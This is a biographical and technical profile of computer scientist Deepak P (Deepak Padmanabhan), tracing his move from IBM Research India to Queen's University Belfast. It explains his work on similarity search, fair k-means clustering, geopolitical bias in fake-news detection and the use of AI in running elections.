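# Deepak P (Deepak Padmanabhan): From IBM Research India to AI Ethics at Queen's University Belfast

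## How did Deepak P get from Kerala to Queen's University Belfast?

Deepak P, who also publishes as Deepak Padmanabhan, is a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast. He trained in India and worked there for IBM, mostly on searching databases and mining text. Around 2020 he took up fairness in clustering, which groups similar records without using labelled examples. Since then he has written more and more about the ethics of AI and its political economy, meaning who owns the technology, who profits from it and how it changes relations between firms, workers and states.

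Readers of AI debates are most likely to come across Deepak P's name in two very short papers in the journal *AI & Society*. *ChatGPT is not OK! That's not (just) because it lies*, published in 2023, is two pages long. *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic*, published in 2024, is three pages long and objects to the agenda that governments and companies promoted around the UK's AI summit of November 2023. By then he had been publishing for two decades, and most of that work is not obviously political.

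### Finding his papers

"Deepak P" is a hard name to search for. The easiest place to start is his entry in dblp, a large open bibliography of computer science, which lists him as *Deepak P 0001*. The number distinguishes him from a P. Deepak at the Government of India in Hyderabad and a Deepak Padmanabhan at the company SICK in Boston. His papers appear there under the names Deepak P, P. Deepak and Deepak Padmanabhan. All three appear in 2012, so the name on a paper doesn't indicate when it was published.

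Two more forms of his name appear on older material. He signed his doctoral thesis Deepak S. Padmanabhan, and Patent Leaderboard's *Deepak S. Padmanabhan* lists two of his IBM patents under that name. His master's thesis is under the name P. Deepak Subramoniam.

Publication years can also be misleading. Deepak P dates the AI safety paper to 2024 and dblp dates it to 2025, because the journal put it online well before assigning it to an issue. As of 2025, his dblp entry lists 85 conference and workshop papers, 30 journal articles and two books.

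### From Kochi to Bangalore

He earned his first degree, a B.Tech in computer science, at Model Engineering College in Kochi, Kerala. *Expert Profile View*, a directory entry at the Indian National Academy of Engineering, instead lists Cochin University of Science and Technology, with the year 2004. These are consistent because the college taught for that university's degrees at the time.

He was already publishing as a student. His first paper dates from 2003 and eight more from 2004, all of them with Jyothi John, Sandeep Parameswaran or both. Several deal with sorting web search results by context, so that a search for "jaguar", for example, would separate pages about cars from pages about cats. This is a clustering problem, and he later tried to make clustering fairer.

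From Kochi he went to the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, in Chennai, for an M.Tech. His March 2006 thesis applied machine learning to text collections and to "case bases", stores of past problems with their solutions. He wrote several papers that year with Deepak Khemani. Khemani and Sutanu Chakraborti later became his two doctoral advisers. Khemani's field is symbolic reasoning, and according to Plaksha University's *Deepak Khemani*, his own doctorate applied memory-based planning to contract bridge. Memory-based planning solves new problems by remembering old ones.

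Deepak P then worked as a researcher in the Information Management Department at IBM Research India in Bangalore. His published biographies do not give dates for the start of that job or the move to Belfast, and his publication record is only a rough guide to both. From 2007 he wrote regularly with Krishna Kummamuru and Anuradha Bhamidipaty on call-centre conversations and mobile phones. In 2009 he and Kummamuru published a paper with sixteen co-authors in IBM's research journal. The firmest date is 2015, when INAE's *Recipients of Young Engineer Award* lists him as a researcher at IBM Research India.

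Navjeevan Express, an Indian news site, described him in January 2020 as a researcher at Queen's. He had probably arrived some time before that. In 2018 he published with Cheng Long, who was a lecturer at Queen's from 2016 to 2018, and with Anna Jurek-Loughrey, another Queen's computer scientist. This is weak evidence, because researchers often write papers with colleagues at other institutions. The two IBM patents from 2017 are even weaker evidence of when he moved, because patent offices often take years to grant an application, and an inventor may have left the company by then.

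He earned his doctorate, also from IIT Madras, while working at IBM. *Deepak Padmanabhan*, his author profile on The Conversation, a news site for academics, dates it to 2013, as does his INAE profile. He dates the thesis itself to March 2014. The two profiles aren't independent evidence against his date, since he supplied the details for INAE's and wrote The Conversation's in the first person. The discrepancy is a matter of months and doesn't affect the rest of this account.

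### Similarity search

Much of his IBM work was on quickly finding the items in a large database that most resemble a given item. The hard part is deciding what counts as resemblance. For example, an engineer with a broken server might want to find old fault reports that resemble the new one in both the hardware involved and the error message. Four reports score as follows, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common.

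| Old report | Hardware | Error message |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.95 |

The engineer could combine the two scores and take the top of the list, which database researchers call a top-K query. The order depends on how she weights the scores, and she can't determine the right weights from the data. With equal weights, B comes first with 0.7. If she gives the error message nine-tenths of the weight, D comes first with 0.875.

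A skyline query uses no weights and keeps every item that no other item beats on all criteria. Here B beats C on hardware (0.7 against 0.5) and on the error message (0.7 against 0.6), so C drops out. A has the best hardware match, D has the best message match, and no item beats B on both criteria, so all three stay in the skyline. One of them would have ranked first whatever weights the engineer picked.

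In 2008, Deepak P and his IBM colleague Prasad Deshpande published work on top-K queries with Kummamuru. In 2009, they published a paper on skyline queries with Debapriyo Majumdar and Raghu Krishnapuram at the database conference EDBT. Skyline queries already existed, and the paper added an efficient way to answer them with arbitrary similarity measures.

Many fast search methods depend on distances that obey the triangle inequality: for any three items,

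d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

This lets a program skip comparisons. If report y is at distance 10 from the query and z is at distance 2 from y, then z must be at least 8 from the query, so the program can rule z out without comparing the two. Similarity judgements that people make by hand need not follow this rule. An engineer might rate server X close to server Y because they share a disk controller, and Y close to Z because they share an operating system, while X and Z have nothing in common. If those distances are 1, 1 and 10, the inequality fails, since it would require X and Z to be at most 2 apart. Measures that break the rule are called non-metric. They can be closer to what a specialist means by "similar", but a program that uses them needs another way to skip items, or it has to check them all.

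The 2010 paper, by Deepak P and Deshpande alone, appeared at VLDB, another database conference, and dealt with the same difficulty for a different query. A reverse nearest-neighbour query finds all the items that have a given item among their own k nearest neighbours. These can differ from the given item's own nearest neighbours. For example, if three houses stand on a straight road at 0, 4 and 5 kilometres and k is 1, the nearest neighbour of the house at 0 is the house at 4, but the house at 4 is nearer to the one at 5. The reverse query therefore returns nothing for the house at 0, and both of the other houses for the one at 4.

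A company with a new product could use such a query to find the customers for whom the product would be among the k closest matches. The crude method finds the neighbours of every item in the database, which takes on the order of a trillion comparisons for a million items. The paper presented a more efficient method that also worked for non-metric measures. A year later the pair combined the two lines of work in a paper on reverse skylines, and in 2015 they published a short book, *Operators for Similarity Search*.

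His first national honour recognised this work. He was one of ten recipients of the Indian National Academy of Engineering's Young Engineer Award for 2015, and he was scheduled to give a talk called "Fast, Accurate and Flexible Similarity Search" at the academy's convention in Pune that December.

The patents come from the same period and match his papers closely. One covers a similarity measure for the paths of moving objects, and the same five people who invented it wrote a 2015 paper on matching paths recorded at inconsistent rates. If two taxis drive the same route but one reports its position every five seconds and the other every minute, a naive point-by-point comparison would make the routes look different. The other patent covers filling gaps in a company's structured records from free text, as when a customer's new address appears only in an email. Deepak P was an inventor on more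 than ten patents in all, according to The Portobello Bookshop's author biography, *Deepak P*.

A few of his early papers look different from the rest. In 2007 he and Bhamidipaty published two short papers at INTERACT, a conference on human-computer interaction. In one, they studied how people on low incomes could spend less on their mobile phones. In the other, they proposed an address book that used symbols, for people who could read only a little. A third paper, in 2008, was also about the cost of phone use.

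These studies are weak evidence of the views behind his later criticism of AI. They are a handful of short papers among dozens on other subjects, and a corporate laboratory had commercial reasons to be interested in such a large group of phone users. In 2007 he also co-wrote a paper that used the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron to measure how responsive its employees were, which does not suggest an early sympathy for monitored workers.

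### Case-based reasoning and the doctorate

His doctoral thesis is titled *Knowledge Management Techniques to Augment Textual CBR*. CBR stands for case-based reasoning, which means solving a new problem by finding similar past problems and adapting their solutions. For example, a customer writes to a help desk that her laptop will not wake from sleep. The system searches old tickets for similar complaints and finds one caused by an outdated graphics driver. A technician adapts the remedy to her model and checks that it works, and the desk files the exchange as a new case.

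Each of those steps is harder when the cases are plain text. The text has no separate fields for "fault" and "cure", and two customers can describe the same fault with no important words in common. Deepak P's papers from these years mostly address the difficulties one at a time.

- In *More or Better* (2011), he, Chakraborti and Khemani looked at how to shrink a collection of written problems and solutions. A smaller collection is quicker to search and easier to maintain, but every deleted record might have been the one that somebody needed.
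- In 2012, with three other colleagues, he worked on dividing documents into two parts. An old ticket often runs straight from complaint to remedy, and a search for similar problems works better if the program knows where the complaint stops.
- In 2013 he returned to the subject with both advisers, this time to suggest better queries to people searching such a collection.
- In 2014 he and Karthik Visweswariah tackled discussion forums, where the task is to pick out the post that contains a solution. Their method was unsupervised, meaning that it looked for patterns in data without labels, so nobody had to mark up thousands of threads first.

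The topic is an understandable choice for an IBM researcher, because companies that run support desks accumulate millions of such records. His earlier papers on call-centre transcripts similarly aimed to recover, from the text of a conversation, the procedure that the agent follows.

Case-based reasoning is also the part of his early work that he never dropped. In 2022 he published a paper with Chakraborti and Adwait Parsodkar on how far a stored case can be trusted. The natural test is whether its neighbours agree with it, but some of them may be wrong, and their reliability depends on their own neighbours, so the reasoning becomes circular. In 2023 the three argued that such circularity has a proper place in the method, and in 2025, with Vishnu Nair, they extended the argument to data-driven algorithms generally in a paper published in *AI and Ethics*.

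### His position in Belfast

Deepak P gives his current title as Associate Professor in the School of Electronics, Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, and INAE lists the same title. The Conversation lists him as Senior Lecturer in AI ethics. The two titles very probably refer to the same job, since British universities traditionally call the grade above lecturer "senior lecturer" and many now call it "associate professor", partly because people abroad understand that better. None of these profiles is dated, so they don't show which title is more recent. The Portobello Bookshop gives his earlier title, Assistant Professor, in its listing of him and his three co-authors on the 2021 book *Data Science for Fake News*.

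He has kept up his ties to India. He is adjunct faculty at IIT Madras, a post he already held in January 2020, according to Navjeevan Express, and he sits on the board of directors of PAMA, an interdisciplinary research institute in Kerala. His book on social and political life in the age of AI came out in Malayalam, Kerala's main language, in 2023, and another Malayalam book followed in 2024.

He is a Senior Member of the IEEE and the ACM, professional bodies for engineers and computer scientists respectively. He is also a Fellow of the UK Higher Education Academy, which recognises university teaching, and a Young Associate of the Indian National Academy of Engineering. He has shared best-paper awards at two conferences, in 2016 for work on using Wikipedia to expand search queries and in 2021 for work on checking health information online.

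### Who he works with

Deshpande was Deepak P's closest collaborator at IBM. He specialised in data management, had a doctorate from the University of Wisconsin and led the laboratory's Information Analytics group, according to ACCS's *Dr. Prasad M Deshpande*, a speaker biography from around 2013. Deepak P later began working with Sameep Mehta, also of IBM. Their papers together date from 2015 to 2018 and cover predicting where people will go next, recognising the people and places named in a search query, and the prize-winning query expansion work.

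Chakraborti kept working with him long after the doctorate, and their joint papers run from 2011 to 2025. His main collaborator in the turn to fairness, Savitha Sam Abraham, also came from IIT Madras. She was a doctoral student there when she, Deepak P and Sowmya Sundaram devised a clustering method that simultaneously handles several sensitive attributes (traits such as gender, race or religion that should not lead to unfair treatment). She later worked with him on outlier detection and predicting readers' emotions.

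In Belfast, Deepak P has written with his colleague Jurek-Loughrey about linking records that refer to the same person, and later about fake reviews and checking medical claims. He writes with another colleague, Muiris MacCarthaigh, about AI in government, including elections and who is accountable for automated decisions.

Stanley Simoes has worked with more than one of these groups. He first appears in 2018 on a paper about extracting information from text, with Khemani and Mehta among the co-authors. From 2021 he worked with Deepak P and MacCarthaigh on fairer forms of k-means, a standard clustering method, and in 2024 he wrote a paper with Deepak P and James Steinhoff on the political economy of web search. Sahely Bhadra, of IIT Palakkad in Kerala, made a similar move. Her papers with Deepak P began in 2019 with time series, such as records of electricity use, and by 2024 the two were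 studying geopolitical bias in fake-news detection software.

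## How did he try to make clustering fair?

Deepak P's main fair clustering methods are variations on the k-means algorithm. He and his colleagues changed what the algorithm minimises. Their first version aimed to give every cluster the same mix of people as the whole dataset. Later versions dealt with how well the centre of a cluster represents the people in it.

### How k-means works

The user chooses the number of clusters, k. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Approach to Improving Fairness in K-means Clustering*, describe the standard procedure:

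1. Pick k starting points as centres.
2. Assign each record to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the records assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no record changes cluster.

Suppose six job applicants have 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 years of experience, k is 2, and the starting centres happen to be 1 and 2. In the first round, only the applicant with 1 year is closer to the first centre. The other five go to the second, which moves to their average, 7.6. The applicants with 2 and 3 years are now closer to 1 than to 7.6, so they switch, and the centres move to 2 and 11. After that, nobody switches and the program stops.

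The goal of k-means is to minimise the sum of the squared distances between records and their centres, called the "k-means loss" below. In this example, the loss is 4. The procedure can stop at a grouping that isn't the best, so researchers usually run it from many random starts.

### Why hiding gender doesn't work

Abraham, Deepak P and Sundaram (2019) explain in *Fairness in Clustering with Multiple Sensitive Attributes* that an employer can't prevent discrimination just by deleting the gender column before running k-means, because other columns carry much of the same information. If men and women score differently on a particular exam, clusters based on its scores will partly separate men from women. Data on career breaks would have a similar effect.

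In their own experiments, they ran k-means on US census records without the gender column and asked for five clusters. The share of women in a cluster differed from the share in the whole dataset by only about 3.7 percentage points on average, but by about 23.5 points in the most skewed cluster.

A skewed cluster does harm when everyone in it gets the same decision. In *Whither Fair Clustering?*, Deepak P (2020) describes how this could happen with government jobs in populous developing countries, which can attract far more applications than anyone can read. The recruiter sorts the applications into perhaps hundreds of clusters and reads one typical application from each. The decision on that application (shortlist, reject or look further) then applies to the whole cluster, so if a cluster is mostly women, the recruiter's judgement of one application decides the outcome for all of them.

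Abraham and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in policing. If the authorities keep surveilling clusters dominated by one ethnic group, they will record more offences in that group, and the next round of clustering will use those records.

### FairKM

Research on fair clustering began with a 2017 conference paper. In *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018) put records into very small balanced sets and then clustered the sets. In a dataset that is half women and half men, for example, each set could pair one woman with one man, who would then always end up in the same cluster.

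That method handled one sensitive attribute with two values. Real records have several attributes, and some have many values. One could treat every combination as a separate group, but the census data that Abraham and colleagues used would then have 17,220 possible groups for 15,682 people. Their method, FairKM (short for Fair K-Means), deals with each attribute separately. It minimises

k-means loss + λ × fairness term,

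where λ is a number that sets how much fairness counts. When λ is 0, FairKM is ordinary k-means. The fairness term is

Σ over clusters (|C| / n)² × Σ over attributes [ average over values of (share in C − share in dataset)² ],

where |C| is the number of records in the cluster and n is the number in the dataset.

For example, a dataset might contain 100 people, half of them women, with gender as the only sensitive attribute. Cluster A has 40 people, including 30 women, and cluster B has the other 60, including 20 women.

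- In A, women make up 0.75 of the cluster against 0.5 of the dataset. The gap is 0.25 and its square is 0.0625. Men have the same gap in the other direction, so the average is also 0.0625. A holds 0.4 of the records, and 0.4² × 0.0625 = 0.01.
- In B, women make up one third of the cluster, so the gap is one sixth and its square is about 0.0278. B holds 0.6 of the records, and 0.6² × 0.0278 = 0.01.

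The fairness term is therefore 0.02. The two contributions are equal because A has 10 more women than it would have at the overall rate, and B has 10 fewer. Ten people are a tenth of the dataset, so each contribution is 0.1 squared, or 0.01.

FairKM goes through the records one at a time and puts each in whichever cluster makes the total smallest. Moving one woman from A to B would cut the fairness term from 0.02 to 0.01805. Abraham and colleagues suggest setting λ to about (n/k)², which is 2,500 here, so the move would lower the weighted fairness term by about 4.9. FairKM moves her if B's centre is close enough to her that the k-means loss rises by less than that.

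Without the squared weight, the program could lower the fairness term by leaving most clusters empty, because large clusters tend to resemble the dataset. Even with the weight, the term is zero when all 100 people are in one cluster, so the k-means loss has to prevent that.

Because of the weight, a cluster of four women and no men would add only 0.0004 to the term, even though an employer might reject exactly that cluster. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that FairKM can make most clusters fairer by making a few less fair. FairKM also treats attributes separately, so a cluster of 50 white women and 50 black men could match the dataset on both gender and race while containing no black women.

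### What the tests found

The first test used records from the 1994 US census, with marital status, relationship status, race, gender and native country as sensitive attributes. The second used 161 physics problems of five types, such as free fall and horizontal motion. The aim was to divide them into question papers that each had a fair mix of types. Each result is an average over 100 random starts. In the table, "average gap" measures how far the shares in a cluster are from those in the dataset, averaged over clusters and attributes.

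| Test | Average gap, k-means | Average gap, FairKM | Loss, k-means | Loss, FairKM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 5 clusters | 0.046 | 0.028 | 1,121 | 1,345 |
| Census, 15 clusters | 0.054 | 0.030 | 838 | 1,235 |
| Physics problems, 5 clusters | 0.170 | 0.017 | 145.6 | 148.1 |

On the census data, FairKM reduced the average gap by 40% with five clusters and 45% with fifteen, but the k-means loss rose substantially, by 20% and 47%. For gender, the gap in the most skewed of five clusters fell from about 23.5 points to 10.5. Fairness for native country, which has 41 values, was 11% worse than under plain k-means with five clusters and 11% better with fifteen.

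On the physics problems, FairKM made the gap 90% smaller with only a 2% higher loss, but there was little cluster structure for it to damage. Plain k-means scored just 0.04 on a standard measure of how well separated clusters are, where 1 is the best score.

Abraham and colleagues also compared FairKM with an earlier fair version of k-means that handles one attribute at a time. FairKM did much better on average, but plain k-means also did much better than the earlier method on the census data, so FairKM's advantage there is only weak evidence in its favor.

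FairKM is also slow. Its running time grows with the square of the number of records, so ten times as many records take about a hundred times as long. The time for ordinary k-means grows only tenfold.

### How well the centre represents people

Even a perfectly balanced cluster can treat its members unequally. In the recruitment example, the recruiter's decision suits applicants who resemble the typical application but may be wrong for those who don't. In *Representativity Fairness in Clustering*, Deepak P and Abraham (2020) call a person's closeness to the centre of their cluster "representativity" and argue that a fair clustering should spread it evenly.

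One of their examples has four points, at (2, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (5, 2). K-means puts the centre at (2.5, 2), which is 2.5 from the rightmost point but only 1.12 from two of the others. Moving the centre to (3, 2) cuts the largest distance to 2.0 but raises the average from 1.56 to 1.71, because the other three points are now a little farther from the centre.

Their method, RFKM, adds two penalties to the k-means loss. One is the sum of the squares of the individual losses, which makes large losses count for more. The other depends only on the record furthest from its centre. In tests on five datasets, the largest distance from a record to its centre was two thirds lower than with k-means on one dataset and 2% to 13% lower on the other four, while the average distance was about 5% higher. None of the datasets describes people (they include measurements of iris flowers and yeast), so the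 tests show that the optimisation works but not who would benefit from it.

### His own doubts

*Whither Fair Clustering?* came out in July 2020, months after the FairKM paper, and much of its criticism applies to FairKM. Deepak P thought the field had adopted a narrow idea of fairness. Most methods divide attributes into sensitive and relevant ones, then try to reproduce the dataset's mix of sensitive attributes in every cluster. Some attributes fit neither category. A career break after a failed start-up is partly a choice and partly bad luck, and he thought it should not count heavily against a candidate. A public employer might also want to consider a candidate's need, or what they achieved with few opportunities.

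He also asked who loses out when clusters are made fairer. Methods based on k-means are likely to make clusters fairer by moving people at the edges, so those people gain or lose more than others. With fairlets, a woman with no similar man nearby gets paired with one she hardly resembles. Researchers reported how much unfairness remained but not whom it affected, and he thought this could keep public bodies from using the methods.

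His remaining objection is the most damaging to FairKM. If an employer shortlists or rejects whole clusters, only the mix of the final shortlist matters. Two clusters of equal size, one with 70% women and one with 30%, make a balanced shortlist if the employer picks both. Requiring balance in each of several hundred clusters makes the problem harder than necessary and lowers the quality of the clusters. He suggested re-running the clustering after each decision, with a fairness target that accounts for the clusters already chosen. He also suggested marking pairs of clusters that should get the same decision because their skews cancel out.

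Other researchers later published a critique of the field as well, *Fair Clustering* (2024).

### Helping the worst-off group

Asking who clustering leaves worse off led Deepak P to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Deepak P took up this idea in a 2021 paper with Stanley Simoes and Muiris MacCarthaigh. In a poster about the paper, Simoes (2022) reported that small changes to k-means clusters could bring them closer to Rawls's principle, but that the method could be improved.

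By then others had applied representativity to groups. *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2020), by Mehrdad Ghadiri, Samira Samadi and Santosh Vempala, measures the average squared distance between each group's members and their cluster centres across the whole dataset. Its algorithm, Fair-Lloyd, tries to reduce that average for the group where it is highest.

In *Cluster-level Group Representativity Fairness in k-means Clustering*, Simoes, Deepak P and MacCarthaigh (2022) argue that averages over the whole dataset can hide unfairness. Suppose women's average squared distance from the cluster centre is 4 in one cluster and 1 in another, while men's is 1 and 4. If there are as many women as men and each group is split evenly between the clusters, both groups average 2.5. The clustering then looks fair, even though each cluster's centre represents one group four times as badly as the other.

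Their method therefore finds the worst-off group in each cluster separately and minimises the sum of those groups' average losses. It starts from the k-means result, then reassigns records and shifts centres. It stops when, over the last ten rounds, the percentage rise in k-means loss exceeds the percentage gain in fairness. They measured success by "average cluster disparity", the percentage by which the worst-off group's loss exceeds the best-off group's, averaged over clusters. The table gives changes relative to plain k-means, with five clusters. The last column shows the measure that Fair-Lloyd is designed to reduce.

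| Test | Average cluster disparity | k-means loss | Loss of the group worst off overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, by sex | −62% | +24% | +24% |
| Census records, by race | −61% | +12% | +9% |
| Credit card records, by sex | −78% | +15% | +17% |

The group that was worst off over the whole dataset ended up further from its centres than it would have been without any attempt to help it. Simoes and colleagues reply that helping this group could harm another group that is worst off in one of the clusters. They consider such harm unacceptable when several groups have a history of disadvantage, such as black people and American Indians.

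The reply is partly convincing for race, where the data had five groups. It is weaker for sex, where there were only two groups and the overall figure got worse by 24% and 17%. This is probably partly because the method counts every cluster equally, regardless of size, so a large gain in a small cluster can outweigh losses for many people in a big one. The tests also don't settle whether Fair-Lloyd is better, because the measure it was designed to reduce rose by 13% on the census data by sex.

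This work is in some tension with *Whither Fair Clustering?*, which objected to demanding fairness in every cluster. The two positions are compatible if they concern different harms. A shortage of women in one shortlisted cluster can be made up in another, but if the recruiter misjudges a woman because she is far from her cluster's centre, it doesn't help her that women in other clusters are close to theirs.

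A revised version, *Towards Fairer Centroids in k-means Clustering* by Simoes, Deepak P and MacCarthaigh, appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2024. It refers readers to the preprint's online record for an extended version, but the original 2022 preprint differs significantly from the conference paper. The method is now called Fair-Centroid, and its objective includes the k-means loss directly, with a setting for the balance between the two aims. The disparity measure is also new, so the percentages above don't apply to this version.

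With between 3 and 12 clusters, Fair-Centroid again reduced disparity within clusters but left the group worst off overall in a worse position than plain k-means did. Simoes and colleagues also give a better example of where their idea would be useful: choosing sites for facilities such as polling stations in a segregated region, where different groups may be worst off in different areas. The method was still slow, with one run on about 46,000 records taking around 80 minutes.

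### Circularity, and the field since 2025

Deepak P's 2025 paper *Incorporating Emergence in Data-driven Algorithms* proposes circular reasoning as a way to build "emergence" into algorithms, meaning properties of a whole that arise from how its parts interact. K-means is also circular, since the centres depend on who is in each cluster and membership depends on where the centres are. The program starts from a guess, then alternately updates the centres and the membership until the answer settles.

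Much of the work on fair clustering since the experiments of 2020 to 2024 is about speed. Zhou and colleagues run ordinary k-means first and then switch a few borderline records between the most unbalanced clusters. The running time grows in proportion to the number of records, and they report much better balance with little loss of quality on seven small datasets. The method is also a clear example of what Deepak P warned about in 2020, because the whole burden of the adjustment falls on people at the edges of clusters.

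*Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (2026) presents three methods that place cluster centres and assign records in separate steps. Changing only the step that updates the centres adapts the methods to other clustering objectives. *Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups* (2025) extends another line of research to data with more than two groups.

Theorists often require each group's share of a cluster to stay between a lower and an upper limit, and then prove how close an algorithm comes to the best possible result. FairKM and Fair-Centroid have no such guarantees, and the evidence for them comes from experiments with a handful of datasets. Deepak P's 2025 publications include no new fair clustering method. Apart from the circularity paper, they deal with AI in government, news and gig work.

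## What has he found and argued about AI in news, elections and work?

In his clustering papers, Deepak P mostly asked whether a program treats people fairly. In the 2020s he increasingly asked who owns such programs, who decides to use them and who is harmed when they go wrong. His research on fake news includes datasets and error rates, while his writing on elections, gig work and web search is mostly argument and relies largely on other people's evidence.

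### Fake news

He began studying fake news after working on text mining and unsupervised learning. In 2020, he and three colleagues published an unsupervised method for detecting fake news. That same year, he, Anoop K and Lajish VL reported that taking account of emotion makes fake health news easier to identify.

He soon also took up the ethics of these tools. In *Ethical Considerations in Data-Driven Fake News Detection*, Deepak P (2021) observed that research had concentrated on building new and effective machine learning methods. Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami (2025) make a similar complaint in *Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout*, calling for detectors that are socially accountable as well as accurate.

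His paper *Geo-political Bias in Fake News Detection AI*, written with Sahely Bhadra, Anna Jurek-Loughrey and two others and published online in 2024, returned to emotion, this time to a bias between regions in how detectors use emotional cues. Such a bias could arise if a detector were trained in a country where serious newspapers use a sober tone and fake-news sites use an angry one. The detector would treat anger as a sign of fakery, so it would flag too many truthful stories from a country where reporters use stronger language. Comparing error rates between regions can reveal the bias but can't prove that emotion is the cause, because the articles will also differ in topic, source and length.

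Mandava, Deepak P and Bhadra (2025), in *News about Global North considered Truthful!*, looked at place names. They conjecture that stories from news sources in the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) are more likely to be true when they cover the richer Global North than when they cover the source's own region. They call this the "geo-political veracity gradient".

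They reason that any story that attracts readers can earn advertising revenue, wherever it is set. Fake news can also earn money from people who want to change opinions. A film producer might pay for praise, for example, or a competitor for an attack. Paying for a story only makes sense if the audience can act on the opinion. Few people would pay Chinese media to smear a US presidential candidate, so they expect fake news to be more local than news in general.

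They tested this on Indian datasets and on ISOT, a popular collection of real and fake articles, which they used to represent the Global North. The table gives the percentage of articles that contain each word.

| Word | Indian, real | Indian, fake | ISOT, real | ISOT, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.08 | 1.23 | 28.76 | 17.72 |
| Trump | 4.55 | 2.44 | 44.83 | 53.34 |
| Britain | 1.34 | 0.27 | 7.16 | 1.04 |
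| Europe | 2.56 | 0.48 | 5.92 | 2.79 |
| Japan | 2.50 | 0.81 | 3.66 | 0.52 |

All five words are roughly two to five times as common in real Indian news as in fake Indian news, as the conjecture predicts. But "Britain" and "Japan" are about seven times as common in real ISOT articles as in fake ones. Around half the ISOT articles mention Trump, so Britain and Japan probably count as foreign news there too. This supports the argument that fake news stays local, but it gives less reason to think the Global South is special.

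Length could also explain the result. If the fake Indian items are shorter than the real ones, almost any word will appear in fewer of them. Mandava and colleagues could have checked this by counting Indian words such as "Delhi", which shouldn't be rarer in fake news if their conjecture is right. All their data from the Global South are Indian, so the results may not hold for Nigeria or Brazil.

They then trained FNDNet, a neural network for detecting fake news, on articles from one region and tested it on the other.

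| Trained on | Tested on | Fake articles caught | Real articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | Indian | 455 of 937 (49%) | 285 of 890 (32%) |
| Indian | ISOT | 90 of 937 (10%) | 6 of 890 (1%) |

Both detectors did badly. They were right 58% and 53% of the time overall, while calling every article fake would have been right 51% of the time. The detector trained on Indian news labelled 95% of the ISOT articles as real, as one would expect if it had learned to associate words like "United States" with true stories.

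Without scores for each detector on its own region, though, it's unclear how much accuracy the detectors lost when tested on another region. The tests also don't show that place names caused the loss. Removing the names and rerunning the detectors would test that better. FNDNet also dates from 2020, so these error rates are weak evidence about current language models.

### Elections

In *AI and Core Electoral Processes* (2023), Deepak P, Simoes and MacCarthaigh examined the use of AI by the officials who run the vote, rather than the more usual topics of campaigns, deepfakes and disinformation. They found very little AI in use there and saw this as a rare chance to discuss the risks before AI is widely adopted. They therefore analysed possible uses and didn't measure harm. They rated five uses but cautioned that the ratings aren't objective.

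| Use of AI | Technology readiness | Risk | Visibility to voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining voter lists | High | Medium | Low |
| Siting polling stations | Medium | Medium | Very low |
| Predicting trouble at polling stations | High | High | Very low |
| Checking voters' identity | Very high | High | Very high |
| Video monitoring | Very high | Very high | High |

They included visibility because the public can't object to a system it doesn't know about. A medium-risk system that nobody notices could do more damage in the long run than a riskier one that people can see.

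Placing **polling stations** to minimise voters' total travel distance can disadvantage rural voters. Suppose a town has two neighbourhoods 4 km apart, each with 1,000 voters, and a village of 100 voters lies 30 km from the nearer one. The authorities can afford two stations. If they put one in each neighbourhood, the villagers travel 30 km each, for a total of 3,000 km. If they put one in the village and one in the town, half the townspeople travel 4 km each, for a total of 4,000 km. A program that minimises total distance will choose the first plan, even though many of the villagers won't make the 30 km journey.

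The station's location depends heavily on the choice of formula. K-means squares the distances, so in this example it would favour a station in the village. Deepak P and colleagues suggest fair clustering to avoid leaving some voters with very long journeys. They also worry that officials will buy software designed for businesses. A café chain wants sites with plenty of passing customers, but an election authority has no competitors and has to serve everyone.

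Even a good plan can be hard to adjust. If an official finds that one proposed site is next to a rubbish dump, moving that station may mean others should move too. The three therefore want software that offers several complete plans. They also suggest using AI to find voters whom any plan serves badly, such as a disabled person with a moderately long journey, so that officials can offer transport or remote voting.

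Automating the upkeep of **voter lists** is likely to remove more names than it adds. A program can compare a list with driving licence records to flag people who seem to have moved, but it can't so easily find eligible people who were never on the list. Wisconsin has used such records, without AI, to identify voters who may have moved and send them postcards asking them to confirm their address. Huber and colleagues (2021) found that the errors disproportionately affected ethnic minorities. Deepak P and colleagues suggest using the same kinds of record to find people missing from the list and invite them to register.

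The strongest evidence of harm in the paper concerns voter identification. The Indian state of Telangana tried face recognition in its 2020 municipal elections, and Allie (2023) found that turnout fell by more than six percentage points. Allie suggests that logistical trouble, a change in fraud or alienation among Muslim voters could explain the drop. These explanations have different implications, because fewer fraudulent votes would mean that the system worked.

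Deepak P and colleagues also cite Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), who found that programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph had error rates of up to 34% for groups such as black women. Matching a voter to a stored picture is a different task, so the figure doesn't measure how many voters a polling station would wrongly turn away.

**Video monitoring** got the worst risk rating. In Bihar, another Indian state, officials have used software that reads voting machines on camera and keeps a parallel count. If the cameras also record voters, they threaten the secret ballot, and the software supplier may learn things that only election officials should know. The three would prefer blurred images or motion sensors, which could reveal violence without identifying anyone.

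They could hardly imagine a reasonable use of AI to predict which polling stations will have trouble. A heavy police presence can keep voters away, and a governing party could have its opponents' areas marked as dangerous. A year earlier, Deepak P and Sowmya Sundaram had published a fairer method for finding "hot spots", with policing as one application. It aims to make the population of the flagged areas representative of the whole population. The election paper presents that method only as a way to limit the damage if the authorities use AI to predict trouble anyway.

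The authors accept that AI could make elections more efficient and save labour. Their broader objection is that public bodies could lose control of decisions to private companies. Governments increasingly buy AI from these companies, and public employees may not understand it well enough to check its suggestions. A public body then remains formally responsible for a decision that a company's product has largely made. The authors call this a form of privatisation.

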